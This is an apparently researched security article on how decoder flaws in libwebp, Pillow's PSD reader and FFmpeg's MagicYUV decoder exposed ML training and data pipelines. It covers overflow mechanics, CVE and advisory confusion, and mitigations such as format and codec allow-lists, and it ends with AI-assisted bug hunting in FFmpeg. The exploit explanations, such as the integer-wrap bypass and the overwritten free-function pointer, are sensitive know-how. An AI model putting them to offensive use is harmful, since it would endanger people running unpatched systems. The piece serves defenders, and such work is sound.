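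### Copies that system updates did not reach

Most people install Pillow and OpenCV as wheels, prebuilt Python packages that in 2023 included their own copies of libwebp. AlmaLinux's *[ALSA-2023:5309] Important* (2023) announced a fixed libwebp for that Linux distribution on September 21. Installing the update fixed every program that used the system's copy, including Pillow if it had been compiled against that copy, once the program restarted. Pillow's wheel kept loading its old copy from the Python environment. A security scan that checked only the operating system's packages would have reported libwebp as fixed while the machine still had a vulnerable decoder.

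Each Python package therefore needed its own new release. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-175* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives Pillow 10.0.1 as the first release with a fixed libwebp, and OSV's *PYSEC-2023-183* (2023) gives 4.8.1.78 for opencv-python. OSV has similar entries for imagecodecs, a package for scientific images (*PYSEC-2023-174*, 2023), and pywebp, a small wrapper around libwebp (*GHSA-f9pm-4g9p-6vm3*, 2023).

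| Software | First fixed version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| libwebp | 1.3.2 | About September 13 (release) |
| Pillow | 10.0.1 | September 20 (advisory) |
| imagecodecs | 2023.9.18 | September 20 (advisory) |
| opencv-python | 4.8.1.78 | September 29 (advisory) |
| pywebp | 0.3.0 | October 6 (advisory) |

OpenCV's developers tagged the underlying C++ release on September 27 (Smorkalov, 2023, *Release OpenCV 4.8.1*), 15 days after Google fixed Chrome and 20 days after the libwebp patch became public. During those 20 days, anyone could read the patch and look for programs that lacked it.

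Smaller projects were slower to release fixes. In *Libwebp*, Birne (2023) listed affected Python packages for the security company Safety. At its last update, on November 14, the list had 21 packages with a fix and 10 without. The unfixed ones included pycolmap, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, and several packages that use neural networks to enlarge images. The fixed ones included decord, a video reader popular in machine learning, though only its macOS wheels had contained the flaw.

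Birne also lists only the macOS wheels of opencv-python as vulnerable, whereas the OSV entry covers all of them. His method may explain the difference, because it identifies a vulnerable libwebp by function names in the compiled file, which builders often strip out. If OpenCV's makers had compiled libwebp directly into their Linux wheels and removed the names, his test would have missed it. The OSV entry is the safer guide, partly because OpenCV issued its fix as a general security release, which suggests that the problem wasn't confined to one operating system.

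His list includes neither torchvision nor TensorFlow. In September 2023, torchvision's own decoders handled JPEG and PNG, and it opened WebP files through Pillow, so updating Pillow was enough. Torchvision added its own WebP decoder in late 2024, after the fix. TensorFlow's standard image function at the time of the overflow read BMP, GIF, JPEG and PNG, so a TensorFlow pipeline was exposed only if it opened WebP files with another package, such as Pillow or OpenCV.

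Pillow and OpenCV still ship libwebp inside their wheels. New installations get a fixed version, but old environments keep the old one until someone updates them. Research teams often pin exact package versions so they can repeat experiments, and a container image saved in August 2023 still contains the libwebp it was saved with. Replacing libwebp doesn't fix any vulnerabilities in Pillow's own C decoders or in the copy of FFmpeg in OpenCV's wheels.

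### One flaw, three CVE numbers

Apple registered the flaw as CVE-2023-41064 and described it as a problem in ImageIO, its image software. Google registered it as CVE-2023-4863, a problem in Chrome. The maintainer of a Python program would not have known from either description to look for libwebp, and a scanner searching for Chrome would find nothing on a training machine.

On September 12 a maintainer of the Nix package collection added the public patch, commenting that nobody had confirmed it was the fix for CVE-2023-4863. *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability* (Geiger and Lesiński, 2023) describes how engineers at Cloudflare, a company that processes images for many websites, found the patch in libwebp's repository that same day and applied it before libwebp had published a fixed release. They also filed advisories for two Rust packages that contained copies of the library. GitHub's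 scanner then treated those advisories as the first case of CVE-2023-4863.

Later in September the flaw received a third CVE number, CVE-2023-5129, this time for libwebp itself. Vumetric's *Chrome zero-day is actually in libwebp (CVE-2023-5129)* (2023) reported it on September 27 as the flaw's new identifier. The number was soon marked as a duplicate, and Google widened the description of CVE-2023-4863 to include libwebp.

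By then the extra number had spread. OSV's entry for Pillow, last modified in February 2026, still gives CVE-2023-5129 as the current number and CVE-2023-4863 as the previous one, which is the wrong way round. The opencv-python entry uses only CVE-2023-4863. One release of Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for cars, lists Rabaud's fix under CVE-2023-5129, and another lists the same fix under CVE-2023-4863. A scanner that matches CVE numbers but doesn't treat these two as duplicates can report one flaw as two. If it discards withdrawn numbers, it can also miss an entry filed under CVE-2023-5129.

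The text of CVE-2023-5129 also gave the wrong cause. As reproduced in Vulners' *DEBIANCVE:CVE-2023-5129*, it stated that the precomputed sizes covered only the first-level tables. But an eight-bit first-level table has exactly 256 entries, and libwebp reserved 410 for the distance code, so the sizes must have included second-level tables. A developer who trusted the description might have enlarged the buffer and left the late validity check in place.

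For OpenCV, the delay in GitHub's advisory database probably caused more trouble than the extra number. The Python community's advisory for opencv-python appeared on September 29, 2023. GitHub's reviewed advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-qr4w-53vh-m672* (2024) reproduces, is dated August 30, 2024. OSV's *GHSA-jh2j-j4j9-crg3* (2024) gives the same date for opencv-python-headless, the variant for servers without a display. A team that relied only on GitHub's reviewed advisories could have been warned 11 months later than the Python community's advisory, about a flaw that attackers were known to have used.

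### Which training pipelines were exposed

A pipeline was exposed in September 2023 if it passed untrusted WebP files to a vulnerable copy of libwebp. The exposure of training pipelines is an inference from package versions and how pipelines call those packages, because the attacks and tests described here involved other software.

Image collection was the most exposed stage. A team running img2dataset with an OpenCV wheel older than 4.8.1.78 would have decoded any WebP file sent by a listed website or by the new owner of an expired domain. Rejecting lossless images would not have reliably prevented an attack, because lossy WebP files can store transparency with lossless compression.

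Pillow wheels older than 10.0.1 exposed filtering, labelling and training jobs to the overflow if the pipeline had kept the original image files instead of img2dataset's re-encoded JPEGs. They also exposed anyone who used them to load a WebP file stored unchanged on a shared dataset hub.

Hawkes triggered the overflow in libwebp's own command-line decoder on an ordinary computer and detected it with a tool that catches invalid memory access. Pillow and OpenCV call the same library, so a similar file would very likely have overflowed the same buffer inside a Python process and could realistically have crashed it.

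Code execution is much less certain. The iPhone attack achieved it, and in November 2023 the research group Dark Navy published a demonstration exploit for Chrome. But the overflow gives an attacker little control over the values it writes, and Beer found that the iPhone attack depended on how Apple's software arranged memory. An attacker would have needed a different memory arrangement for a Python process on Linux, and probably a way around ASLR. A crawler that ran for weeks and restarted after each crash would still have allowed many attempts.

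Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4863* warns that servers that process images with libwebp may also be affected, and offers no workaround other than updating the library. Red Hat scored the flaw at 9.6 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 8.8, but both scores are for attacks that require a user action, such as opening a web page. An attack on an automated image job doesn't need that step. Cloudflare's image servers are more like a collection pipeline than a phone is, because they decode large numbers of pictures from strangers. Geiger and Lesiński report that Cloudflare searched its logs and found no sign that anyone had tried to exploit the flaw against it, and they believe the attackers were targeting individuals.

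## The 2026 Photoshop-file flaw in Pillow and its incomplete fix

Pillow bundles copies of libraries such as libwebp and also contains its own C code. In February 2026, its maintainers fixed a flaw in this code that let a Photoshop (PSD) file trigger an out-of-bounds write. The fix left another way to cause the same write, which the maintainers closed in a release seven weeks later. Few people train models on PSD files, but a pipeline that expects only photographs can still open one.

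### How Pillow chooses a decoder

Most programs that use Pillow open pictures with `Image.open`. According to Pillow's *Image file formats* page, this function "identifies files from their contents, not their names", so a Photoshop file renamed `holiday.jpg` will still reach the PSD reader.

Pillow's guide *Writing your own image plugin* describes the two stages of opening a picture. Each format has a plugin, which usually contains a short test for recognising files in that format. Pillow passes the first 16 bytes of the file to one plugin after another until one accepts them (a PSD file starts with the characters `8BPS`). That plugin parses the header and records the picture's size and colour type. Pillow decodes the pixels only when the program requests them, and for most formats it does so in C. A job that uses Pillow just to read a picture's width and height normally doesn't run the pixel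 decoder.

Pillow developer hugovk explains in *Speeding up Pillow's open and save* that Pillow first tries its plugins for common formats (BMP, GIF, JPEG, PPM and PNG). If none of them accepts the file, it loads the other 42 plugins and tries those too. The package has worked this way since at least 2000, when it had 33 plugins.

Since version 12.2.0, Pillow has checked the file extension first and loaded only the matching plugin, which made opening a WebP file 14 times faster in hugovk's tests. A PSD file renamed `holiday.jpg` can still reach the PSD plugin, because Pillow falls back on the old search if the JPEG plugin rejects the file. Loaders that read pictures out of an archive often pass Pillow the bytes without a filename, so there is no extension to check.

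Pillow's *Security* page describes untrusted image data as the package's main attack surface and reports more than 40 parsers behind `Image.open`. One reads textures from the game World of Warcraft. A training job that calls `Image.open` with its default settings exposes nearly all of these parsers to whoever supplied the file.

### A tile that starts outside the picture

A plugin gives Pillow a list of tiles to decode. Each tile specifies a decoder, the rectangle of the image to fill, where its data begins in the file and any settings the decoder needs. For most formats, one tile covers the whole image. A PSD file stores a layer's colour channels one after another, so the plugin creates a tile for each channel.

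Photoshop layers can extend past the edge of the image and so have negative coordinates. One of Pillow's own test files has a layer that runs from (−50, −50) to (50, 50). Debian's *CVE-2026-25990* page traces the flaw to a change in Pillow 10.3.0, released in April 2024. That change probably made Pillow read negative layer positions correctly, since older versions don't have the flaw.

The PSD plugin is written in Python and passes each rectangle to C code. Before decoding, the C code converted the rectangle into an offset (its left edge) and a size (its width). It then checked that the size was positive and that the offset plus the size did not exceed the picture's width. It did the same for the vertical dimension.

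Suppose the picture is 100 pixels wide. A tile with an offset of 20 and a size of 60 ends at 80, so it fits and passes the check. A tile with an offset of −50 and a size of 100 ends at 50, so it also passes, even though half of it lies to the left of the picture. The decoder then starts writing 50 pixels too early, which in the top row is before the start of the buffer.

*Fix OOB Write with invalid tile extents* (Murray and Soroos, 2026) added the missing check that neither offset is negative, and made the same change in the code that saves images. Pillow's release notes, *12.1.1 (2026-02-11)* (2026), credit Yarden Porat with reporting the flaw. The flaw is numbered CVE-2026-25990, but Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Pillow 12.1.1 released with fix for CVE-2026-25990* that the online release notes at first gave the wrong number.

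OSV's *GHSA-cfh3-3jmp-rvhc* (2026) gives the affected range as 10.3.0 up to, but not including, 12.1.1. That covers eight releases over almost two years.

### Why the first fix failed

The corrected check still added offset and size before comparing the result with the picture's width, and it did so in signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. For an offset of 2,000,000,000 and a size of 200,000,000, the true sum is 2,200,000,000. The C standard doesn't define what happens next, but in practice the result usually wraps round by 2³², or 4,294,967,296:

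2,200,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −2,094,967,296

This is less than 100, so the tile appears to end inside the picture. The offset isn't negative and the size is positive, so the tile meets the other conditions too, although it begins two billion pixels to the right of the picture.

| Tile in a picture 100 pixels wide | Offset | Size | Computed sum | 10.3.0 to 12.1.0 | 12.1.1 | 12.2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
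| Inside the picture | 20 | 60 | 80 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Negative offset | −50 | 100 | 50 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Sum wraps round | 2,000,000,000 | 200,000,000 | −2,094,967,296 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

Andrew Murray wrote the second fix on February 18, a week after the first. *python3-pillow* (Prajapati, 2026) reproduces the code. The new fix checks the rectangle's edges as the plugin supplied them, without adding anything first. It requires the left edge to be at least 0 and the right edge to be greater than the left but no greater than the picture's width. In the wrapped example, the right edge is negative, so the tile fails the check. Pillow calculates the size only after these tests, when both edges lie between 0 and the picture's width, so subtracting one from the other cannot overflow.

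The second fix also rejects negative offsets in the shared code for decoders written in Python, which the first fix had left alone.

Pillow released this fix in version 12.2.0 on April 1. The release notes, Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026), state that the earlier checks "did not consider integer overflow" but give no CVE number. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-pwv6-vv43-88gr* (2026), came out on May 4, and OSV's *CVE-2026-42311* (2026) dates the CVE entry to May 9. A team that had promptly installed 12.1.1 and then relied on a scanner to report new flaws would probably not have learned of this one during the first month after the fix was released.

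Linux distributions often copy a fix into an older version instead of moving to a new one, which complicates version checks. Debian's package with the first fix is still numbered 11.1.0, which is within the affected range, so a scanner that compares only the main version number would report it as vulnerable. The second fix took longer to reach some users. On September 8, five months after the release of 12.2.0, Prajapati submitted it for a collection of Python packages used to build Linux systems for devices. That collection still used Pillow 10.3.0, with the first fix already added.

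### What an attacker could gain

The public evidence establishes an out-of-bounds write. The advisory for the second flaw says that memory corruption could "potentially" lead to a crash or code execution, but neither advisory reports that anyone has exploited Pillow to run code, in a data loader or any other program. The tile in the last row of the table would most likely crash the process, because memory that far from the buffer seldom belongs to the process.

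The severity scores differ because the people who assigned them made different assumptions about the attack. GitHub's advisory for the first flaw, as OSV reproduces it, gives a score of 8.9 out of 10 for an attack over a network. The CVE record, MITRE's *Pillow has an out-of-bounds write when loading PSD images* (2026), lists the attack as local, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25990* (2026) gives the resulting score as 8.6. Both scores are for an attacker who could read data, change data and stop the program. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25990* (2026) gives 7.5, under an older version of the scoring system, for a network attack that can only stop the program. That limit on the damage is closest to what anyone has shown. The "network" rating follows FIRST's advice to score a library as if a program passed it images from strangers.

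The records also conflict on whether anyone had published a proof of concept. The database GCVE (2026) includes an assessment that the American cybersecurity agency CISA made within half an hour of the CVE entry's publication. CISA marked exploitation as "none", which in its system means no known attacks and no public proof of concept. But the score of 8.9 includes a code for an available proof of concept. Such a proof might be only a file that triggers the write.

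How a program uses Pillow probably matters more to a training team than any of these scores. A PSD file normally contains both separate layers and a merged picture of all of them. In an old version of the plugin, Debian's *PsdImagePlugin.py*, the merged picture's tile starts at (0, 0), and the layers are in a separate list. Pillow treats layers as frames, like those of an animation, and decodes one only after a program selects it.

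If the affected versions still work this way, a typical loader that opens a picture and converts it to RGB would decode only the merged picture and never use a layer's negative offset. A job that steps through every frame, perhaps to handle animated GIFs, would also decode the layers. The advisories don't mention this distinction and warn only about "loading" a crafted file, so a team shouldn't postpone the update on the grounds that its loader reads only the merged picture.

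A standard image crawl would probably also discard a malicious PSD file. By default, img2dataset decodes images with OpenCV, which has no PSD reader, so it drops the file. The file could still reach Pillow if the crawler stored everything unchanged, if someone downloaded it from a dataset hub, or if an upload service checked only the extension. These conclusions are inferred from how the programs work, as nobody has published a test of the flaw on a training pipeline.

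### Restricting the formats

Since version 8.0.0, `Image.open` has had a `formats` parameter, which Pillow's *8.0.0* release notes describe as a list of formats to try. With `formats=["JPEG", "PNG", "WEBP"]`, Pillow never passes the file to the PSD plugin. The renamed Photoshop file then causes the same error as any unreadable picture, and the loader can skip it. The maintainers recommended restricting formats as a workaround for people who couldn't install 12.1.1 immediately. It also blocks the second flaw, although the advisory for that flaw lists only changing version as a remedy.

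Permitting only a short list of formats also protects against flaws in Pillow's other file readers. In the same release as the second PSD fix, the maintainers limited how much data Pillow would decompress from a file in FITS, an astronomy format. In July, according to Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026), they fixed an out-of-bounds read in the reader for McIdas, a weather-satellite image format, and an endless loop in the reader for EPS, a print format. A program that had blocked only PSD would have remained exposed to all three flaws.

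The restriction excludes very little from a crawl of ordinary photographs, because browsers don't display PSD files and websites rarely use them as pictures. A scraper meant to collect every format loses more, since the three-format list also excludes GIF, AVIF, TIFF and JPEG 2000. Archives, microscopes and satellites produce many TIFF files, so a team that collects scientific images may need them. The team can add TIFF to the list and accept the risk of one more parser, or send unusual files to an isolated process. FFmpeg allows a similar restriction on its video decoders.

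The `formats` parameter applies only to the `Image.open` call that includes it. Libraries such as torchvision and Hugging Face Datasets normally call `Image.open` themselves, so a team may need to replace that step. A team using Datasets can set `decode=False` and open the files itself with a list of allowed formats.

Restricting formats does not protect against flaws in the permitted decoders. A pipeline that allowed WebP would still have been exposed to the libwebp overflow. Nor does it protect against errors in processing after decoding. The July release also fixed out-of-bounds writes in Pillow's cropping and pasting functions, which very large box dimensions could trigger. The calling program usually chooses those dimensions, but many object-detection datasets include a box for each object, and a job that crops images to those boxes uses dimensions that a stranger may have written.

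### Decoders in memory-safe languages

Memory-safe image decoders exist. The `image` library for Rust reads JPEG, PNG and WebP, and Pillow has decoders written in Python for a few formats, including DDS and BLP, which games use for textures. But training pipelines make little use of them. WebDataset, torchvision, DALI and FFCV all decode common image formats with C or C++ code by default.

In a memory-safe language, a tile with a bad offset would normally have caused an error instead of a write outside the buffer. Pillow's PSD parser was already in Python, so rewriting only the parser would not have been enough. The parser read the coordinates without any memory error and passed them to the C code that wrote the pixels.

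## The 2026 MagicYUV flaw in FFmpeg and video datasets

Much like Pillow with images, FFmpeg identifies a video's format from the file's contents and passes the data to a matching decoder. It has hundreds of decoders by default. In June 2026 the software security company JFrog disclosed a heap overflow in the decoder for MagicYUV, a codec that few people outside video editing use. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) describes crashes in most of the programs the company tested and code execution in two, from a video file of only 50 kilobytes.

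### From container to decoder

FFmpeg is a free set of C libraries and command-line programs for reading, converting and writing sound and video. Most media players are built on it, according to *FFmpeg 9.0* (Kempf, 2026). Training pipelines usually use it through PyAV, TorchCodec, OpenCV or the `ffmpeg` program itself. The code changes quickly, and version 9.0, released in August 2026, contains more than 2,200 changes that over 160 people made in about four and a half months.

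FFmpeg's container parsers are in the libavformat library, and its decoders are in libavcodec. As FFmpeg's *Demuxing* explains, libavformat recognises the container, reads its header and splits the file into packets, each holding one or more compressed frames from a single stream. Libavformat doesn't check that a packet contains a valid frame.

A video container labels each stream with a short code for its codec, and FFmpeg uses that code to select the decoder that receives the stream's packets. Whoever makes a file can therefore choose the decoder by writing its code into the header. Even if every other clip in a dataset is H.264, one added file can make FFmpeg run a different decoder.

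FFmpeg's users expect it to open any file they have, so a default build includes all the decoders in FFmpeg's own source code. Only decoders that rely on outside libraries need to be enabled separately, according to FFmpeg's list of supported formats. Many of the built-in decoders are for old games, discontinued cameras or professional editing. MagicYUV is a lossless editing format, so an editor can save a video repeatedly without degrading it. Its decoder is about 600 lines of code, and JFrog found it enabled in the packages of all five Linux distributions it checked.

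### The seventeenth row

Video codecs usually store brightness separately from colour. The eye sees less fine detail in colour, so a common arrangement keeps one brightness plane at full size and two colour planes at half the width and height. MagicYUV also cuts each frame into horizontal strips called slices, which a program can decode independently. The file specifies how many rows each slice has.

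JFrog's example is a frame 32 rows high. Each colour plane has half as many rows, so FFmpeg reserves a 16-row buffer for it. Two slices of 16 rows would each fill eight rows of that buffer. JFrog's file instead specifies slices of 31 rows, so the first slice covers 31 rows of the frame and the second covers the remaining one. The decoder rounds half of 31 up to 16, so the first slice fills the whole buffer. The decoder also rounds the second slice's half row up to one row, which it writes past the end of the buffer.

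| Frame of 32 rows | Slices of 16 rows | Slices of 31 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Frame rows in each slice | 16 and 16 | 31 and 1 |
| Half of that | 8 and 8 | 15.5 and 0.5 |
| Colour rows after rounding up | 8 and 8 | 16 and 1 |
| Colour rows written | 16 | 17 |
| Colour rows reserved | 16 | 16 |

Rounding up makes sense, because half a row of colour still needs a full row of memory. But FFmpeg's code for reserving memory rounded once for the whole frame, while the decoder rounded once for every slice.

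The frame in JFrog's file is 1,280 pixels wide, so the extra row of colour is 640 bytes long. MagicYUV lets a file store a slice uncompressed, and the decoder then just copies the bytes, so the attacker can choose all 640. The libwebp overflow gave attackers far less control over what they wrote.

Six years earlier, in February 2020, Niedermayer (2020), in *avcodec/magicyuv*, fixed an out-of-bounds access that Google's OSS-Fuzz had found in the same decoder. The fix added a check on the slice height for interlaced video, which stores odd and even lines separately, but not for non-interlaced video. Fuzzing also found an out-of-bounds write elsewhere in the decoder, which Niedermayer, in *avcodec/magicyuv*, corrected with a one-character change, but it did not find the rounding error.

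### What JFrog ran and what it inferred

FFmpeg keeps a record for each picture buffer that includes the address of the function that frees the buffer. In the version that JFrog attacked, the extra row could overwrite this record. JFrog replaced the address with that of a function it had chosen, and FFmpeg called that function when it finished with the frame.

JFrog first did this against Jellyfin, a program for running a private video library. Jellyfin scans new files automatically, so JFrog only had to put the video in the library folder, and the scan ran JFrog's commands under Jellyfin's account. But JFrog had switched ASLR off. JFrog acknowledges that the exploit fails on a default Linux system, where ASLR is on, because it contains fixed addresses.

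JFrog then adapted the exploit to Nextcloud, a file-storage program, which ran the commands while making a preview image. Administrators have to turn on that kind of preview. JFrog does not say whether ASLR was on for this run, but it was almost certainly off there too, because JFrog describes the exploit as dependent on fixed addresses and says that nobody has demonstrated a way around ASLR with this flaw.

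Even without ASLR, the exploit depended on how memory was arranged. JFrog had to recalibrate it three times for Jellyfin, because the threading option and even the length of the file's path changed that arrangement. A different memory allocator would also have stopped it. Someone who uploads a clip to a dataset hub doesn't know these details about the machines that will open it, though guessing them would be easier because many teams run the same public container images.

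The only machine-learning program that JFrog reports testing is vLLM, which serves language models, including some that accept video. The file crashed it in all three runs. vLLM decodes video through PyAV inside its own process, so a crash can interrupt service for everyone using that server.

JFrog's code-execution method did not work unchanged on vLLM. PyAV was using the older FFmpeg 4.4 supplied with Ubuntu 22.04, where the record that JFrog had overwritten sits before the colour plane in memory, so the overflow cannot reach it. JFrog thinks other methods could work but has not demonstrated one. PyAV's wheels contain their own copy of FFmpeg, which may arrange memory differently, and JFrog does not describe testing them.

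JFrog also names Hugging Face Datasets, NVIDIA's DALI and Ray (which spreads Python jobs over many machines), inferring that they are exposed because they can pass video to FFmpeg. DALI's exposure depends on its configuration, since FFmpeg is only one of the decoders it can use. OpenCV is a less clear case because JFrog lists a specific kind of crash for it but does not describe a run that produced it.

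| Software | Basis for the finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfin | Exploit run with ASLR off | Code execution |
| Nextcloud, with optional video previews | Exploit run, ASLR setting not given | Code execution |
| vLLM | Three runs | Three crashes |
| mpv, Kodi, OBS Studio, Immich, PhotoPrism | Test file | Crash |
| Emby | Test file | Memory corruption without an error |
| OpenCV | Listed with a specific crash, no run described | Crash likely |
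| Hugging Face Datasets, DALI, Ray | Design only | Untested |

The evidence that machine-learning systems contained the faulty decoder is stronger than the evidence that anyone could exploit it there. MITRE's CVE record, *Heap out-of-bounds write via odd slice_height in FFmpeg MagicYUV decoder* (2026), lists affected Red Hat products, all of which are for AI. They include vLLM containers for several types of processor and system images for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The list shows which products ship the library, but not whether they pass untrusted videos to it.

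NHS England's *FFmpeg Releases Update for Vulnerability in MagicYUV Decoder*, a June 25 alert, told organisations to pay particular attention to AI pipelines that process video. It rated exploitation as likely because JFrog's method was public. A week earlier, before JFrog's article appeared, CISA had marked exploitation as "none".

### Reading the metadata was enough

Jellyfin ran `ffprobe`, FFmpeg's tool for describing media files, on JFrog's video to collect details for its catalogue. This ran the MagicYUV decoder, even though Jellyfin never played the video.

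In FFmpeg, opening a file and probing it are separate steps. The function that opens a file reads the header without starting a decoder. Some headers contain too little information, so FFmpeg recommends calling a second function, which "tries to read and decode a few frames". The developers avoid decoding at this point in most cases because it "takes longer and uses more memory", according to a source code comment that doesn't mention security. If details such as the pixel arrangement are still missing, FFmpeg opens the decoder and tries to decode a frame.

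Jellyfin's command also requested information about the first frame, which a plain probe doesn't do, so the test doesn't prove that every metadata query triggers the flaw. The source code suggests that many would. Red Hat has since recorded an overflow in another FFmpeg decoder, the one for CineForm video. Ganesh (2026), in *FFmpeg*, writes that a crafted AVI file triggers this overflow "during stream probing".

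When a pipeline filters clips by length or resolution, the probe that reads these properties may be the first step that decodes the video. Cutting a clip by copying its compressed stream normally starts with a probe too. A team might run both jobs on the machine that downloads the videos, believing that nothing there decodes video.

### Crashes, retries and silent damage

JFrog's basic test file didn't crash every program. The media servers Jellyfin and Emby processed it and finished normally, with no error message. JFrog then ran the same version of FFmpeg with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory access, and detected the same out-of-bounds write. The extra row had damaged memory that the ordinary build did not check before it exited.

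JFrog argues that a server handling hundreds of such files accumulates damage with each one. This seems wrong for Jellyfin, which runs `ffprobe` as a separate program, so the damaged memory is freed when that program exits. The argument fits a data loader much better, because PyAV and TorchCodec decode inside a Python process that may run for days.

A clip that damages memory without causing an error can also pass the filtering job and reach the training set, where it may crash the training machines if they use a different build of FFmpeg. If the clip had crashed the filtering job, it would probably never have reached the training set.

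The effect of a crash depends on which process fails. If a pipeline starts `ffmpeg` separately for each video, a crash loses one clip and the pipeline can continue. If a PyTorch loading worker crashes, the training process normally stops with an error, and in a run spread over many machines, the other training processes can't continue without it. The scheduler then restarts the job from its last checkpoint. If the job reads its data in the same order, it will reach the same clip and crash again.

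Suppose a run uses 512 GPUs that cost $2 an hour each, and a bad clip comes up half an hour after a checkpoint. Each attempt wastes $512, so ten automatic restarts cost more than $5,000, and the run makes no progress. If the job shuffles its data differently after each restart, the crashes come at irregular times and look like faulty hardware. Logging each file's name before decoding it makes the cause easy to find and lets the job skip that file next time.

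JFrog's cost estimates, which it presents as theoretical, are for cloud services that retry failed jobs. It calculates that with 25 retries, the default in one popular job queue, a single upload costs the victim about 114 times as much as normal. It also estimates that an attacker sending one kilobyte a second could cost a company about $200 a day on Amazon's Lambda service. That works out at roughly 1,700 files a day and 12 cents a file, which seems high for jobs that crash almost immediately. Limiting retries per file would prevent most of the extra cost.

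### Updating FFmpeg

JFrog reported the flaw to FFmpeg's developers on May 13, and they released the fix in version 8.1.2 on June 17. They also fixed older versions that many systems still use. FreeBSD's *ffmpeg -- Out-of-bounds write* (2026) lists 4.4.7 and 6.1.6 as safe, AhnLab's *FFmpeg Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-8461)* adds 8.0.3, and Fedora's ticket, which Hanwate (2026) opened, adds 7.1.5. The CVE record lists everything before 8.1.2 as affected, so a scanner that follows it will wrongly flag all four.

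JFrog gives two slightly different descriptions of the new check. According to *FFmpeg is vulnerable to a Heap Out-of-Bounds Write in the MagicYUV Decoder* (2026), FFmpeg now rejects any slice height that doesn't divide evenly into colour rows. The patch printed in JFrog's longer article instead checks whether the slices are tall enough. A team that has to patch an old version by hand is better off taking the code from FFmpeg's own repository.

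Updating the operating system's FFmpeg does not update the copies inside PyAV and OpenCV wheels, just as updating the system's libwebp did not update Pillow's copy. The test that JFrog recommends, and NHS England repeats, can also mislead. It checks whether the installed `ffmpeg` program has a MagicYUV decoder, but the repaired version 8.1.2 still has one, so the test gives the same result on repaired and vulnerable systems. It also does not check Python packages.

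Projects that depend on FFmpeg responded differently to JFrog's reports. Jellyfin moved to a newer FFmpeg within two days. Nextcloud replied that it considered the report a non-issue because the flaw was outside its own code. Nextcloud administrators would therefore have needed to look outside Nextcloud's updates for the fix.

Version 8.1.2 is also vulnerable to later flaws. The CineForm flaw affects versions before 9.0, and Debian lists several more that affect versions before 9.1.

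### Switching decoders off

A team that can't update FFmpeg can rebuild it without the MagicYUV decoder by setting a single build option. This removes the faulty code, and ordinary web video hardly ever uses the format. But, like blocking only PSD files in Pillow, the rebuild leaves every other decoder in place, including the one for CineForm.

An allow-list permits only the decoders a job needs. The strictest version leaves all others out of the build. Balint (2015), in *FFMPEg security question*, quotes a recipe that disables everything in FFmpeg and then adds back one container parser and two decoders. Plex, a commercial media server, builds its FFmpeg on this principle. JFrog calls this approach the only effective defence it observed, and found it in no other project it tested.

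FFmpeg can also apply a decoder allow-list at runtime. Niedermayer (2014) added the `codec_whitelist` option in *avcodec* "for improved security". FFmpeg allows every decoder unless a program sets this option. The list also applies during probing, which matters because a check after probing would come too late. A log from Polzer, in *codec_whitelist does not influence codec picking*, shows FFmpeg refusing an unlisted decoder while still collecting stream information.

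Polzer posted the log because the option had stopped the Chromium browser from playing Opus, a common audio codec, on Alpine Linux. FFmpeg had two Opus decoders, and only one was on the list. It selected the other and, because that decoder was not on the list, did not decode the audio. Anyone writing a list therefore has to name the exact decoders that FFmpeg will select, and should test the list on a sample of the dataset.

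A training team can use the option only if its Python loader can pass settings to FFmpeg. Otherwise, the team can give the loader a copy of FFmpeg built with few decoders, or use an isolated process to screen each file with `ffprobe` and an allow-list before loading it. A list for web video might contain H.264, HEVC, VP9 and AV1, plus two or three audio decoders. As with Pillow's `formats` list, the team still has to install updates for the decoders it allows.

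### Would accepting only MP4 have helped?

JFrog's video worked as an AVI, MKV or MOV file but not as an MP4, because MP4 has no registered code for MagicYUV. A pipeline limited to MP4 files is still exposed if it checks only the file's name, since FFmpeg will open a MOV file called `clip.mp4` as a MOV.

It is better to restrict FFmpeg's container parsers, using its `format_whitelist` option. Carl Eugen, in *format_whitelist and fFMPEG command*, recommends this because software as large as FFmpeg contains many bugs, including some unknown ones relevant to security. But FFmpeg reads MP4 and MOV with the same parser. Moritz, in *format_whitelist and fFMPEG command*, found that the parser's name is `mov,mp4,m4a,3gp,3g2,mj2`, so a list that allows MP4 also allows MOV. A program can tell the two apart by a label inside the file, but whoever creates the file writes that label.

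AWS's fine-tuning service accepts MOV files, and Google Cloud's may too, so either could receive a MagicYUV stream. Outsiders don't know whether either service has a decoder for it.

Storing every clip as MP4 protects the later stages from this codec. FFmpeg should refuse to copy a MagicYUV stream into an MP4 file, so a pipeline that cuts clips by copying streams would drop JFrog's video at that step, although the probe before the copy would probably have already run the decoder. But MP4 files can carry H.264, HEVC and AV1, and an MP4-only rule would not stop a video that exploits a flaw in any of those decoders.

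## FFmpeg flaws found by AI in 2026: audio, rare codecs and hardware decoding

JFrog was one of several companies looking for flaws in FFmpeg. Google, Anthropic, depthfirst and AISLE all searched it with AI between 2025 and August 2026. Many of the flaws they reported are in decoders that very few people choose to use. Some are in audio decoders, which training pipelines have run more often since Hugging Face moved its audio loading to FFmpeg.

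Google (2014) had already fuzzed FFmpeg in a project that led to about a thousand fixes. It advised people not to process untrusted media with FFmpeg until Google could declare it "fuzz clean", and to run it with reduced privileges if they had to do so anyway.

### The four searches

Google's Project Zero and DeepMind teams developed its tool, Big Sleep. According to depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, Google disclosed 13 FFmpeg flaws. Debian lists six from 2025 that are probably among them, though it doesn't name the finders. These six are in the readers for OpenEXR images, DHAV surveillance video and a video codec from LucasArts games.

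*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws. The model first ranked the source files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Each run focused on one file, in a container with no internet access. The model read the code, guessed at a flaw and ran the program to test the guess. AddressSanitizer, the memory checker that JFrog also used, showed whether an out-of-bounds access had happened. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

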